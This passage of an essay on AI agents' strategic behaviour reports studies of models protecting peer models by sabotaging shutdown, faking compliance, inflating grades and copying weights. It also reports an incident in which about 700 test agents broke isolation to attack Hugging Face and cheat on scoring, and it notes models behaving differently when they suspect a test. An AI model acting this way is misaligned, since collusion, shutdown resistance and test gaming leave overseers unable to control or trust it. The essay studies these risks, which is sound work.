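Some models protect each other without being told to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, misbehaved to protect another model. They made deliberate errors, disabled shutdown procedures, pretended to follow their instructions and copied the other model's weights elsewhere. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models inflated the grades of weak peers to keep them above the shutdown threshold. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the magazine that the prompt had not mentioned protecting peers.

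The motive is uncertain. Models may be imitating the loyalty they have read about in human stories. But the consequences for people are similar whatever the motive. When a developer tries to shut down one system, others may try to prevent it, and a developer that uses one model to supervise another can't assume the supervisor is on the developer's side.

A real incident in July 2026 showed cooperation on a much larger scale. OpenAI was running a hacking test on many agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. METR had access to about 1,300 records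 of what individual agents did and thought. Agents that found the others were often delighted. They recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in partly because they were inclined to help their "peers".

The agents had never met, and anybody could post under any name, yet they shared discoveries and took orders from each other, which is the opposite of a chain of suspicion. They began to sign messages cryptographically only after one agent accidentally impersonated another, near the end of the period METR studied, and less than 1% of all messages were signed. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. That would normally be a costly signal of good will, but many of these agents were already unlikely to pass.

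The agents weren't strangers in Liu's sense, however. They were instances of the same or similar models, many had the same problem, and none gained from another's failure. They had so little to fight over that they had no reason to fear a strike. Agents that bargain for rival companies would have such a reason, and the incident is little evidence of how they would behave. METR also relied on often unreliable AI systems for much of the analysis, and its records were not quite complete. Still, the incident is strong evidence that agents built by one company can act together without a history of dealings or proof of identity. This favors peace among agents, but it also means that people can't count as much on the agents' mutual distrust to keep them in check.

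### When the stakes are real

A language model playing a president in a game has no country to lose, so if it recognizes that it is in a game, it may use nuclear weapons more readily than it would advise a real government to. If it suspects a safety test, it may instead behave better than usual. The rates in these studies could therefore be too high or too low, and they are not reliable estimates of the base threat π from real AI systems.

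Comparisons within a study are more useful. If a model is restrained in one version of a game and ruthless in another, its restraint is not a fixed trait, even if the game is artificial. GPT-5.2, for example, would have seemed timid to anyone who saw only Payne's games without deadlines. Good behavior in a safety test is therefore weak evidence unless the test varies deadlines, opponents and the number of agents, and repeats each case many times.

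The models in these studies are already behind the best ones of late 2026, and the effect of better reasoning would depend on the game. In the rocket game, players who reasoned perfectly, and knew that the others did too, would neither arm nor strike, so more capable agents might do better than the students. In the ten-round game, perfect reasoning about the payoffs leads to an attack in the first round, and the models had already worked that out. An enforceable agreement not to attack, or a rule that removed the gain from attacking first, could have prevented an attack there, but more intelligence would not have.
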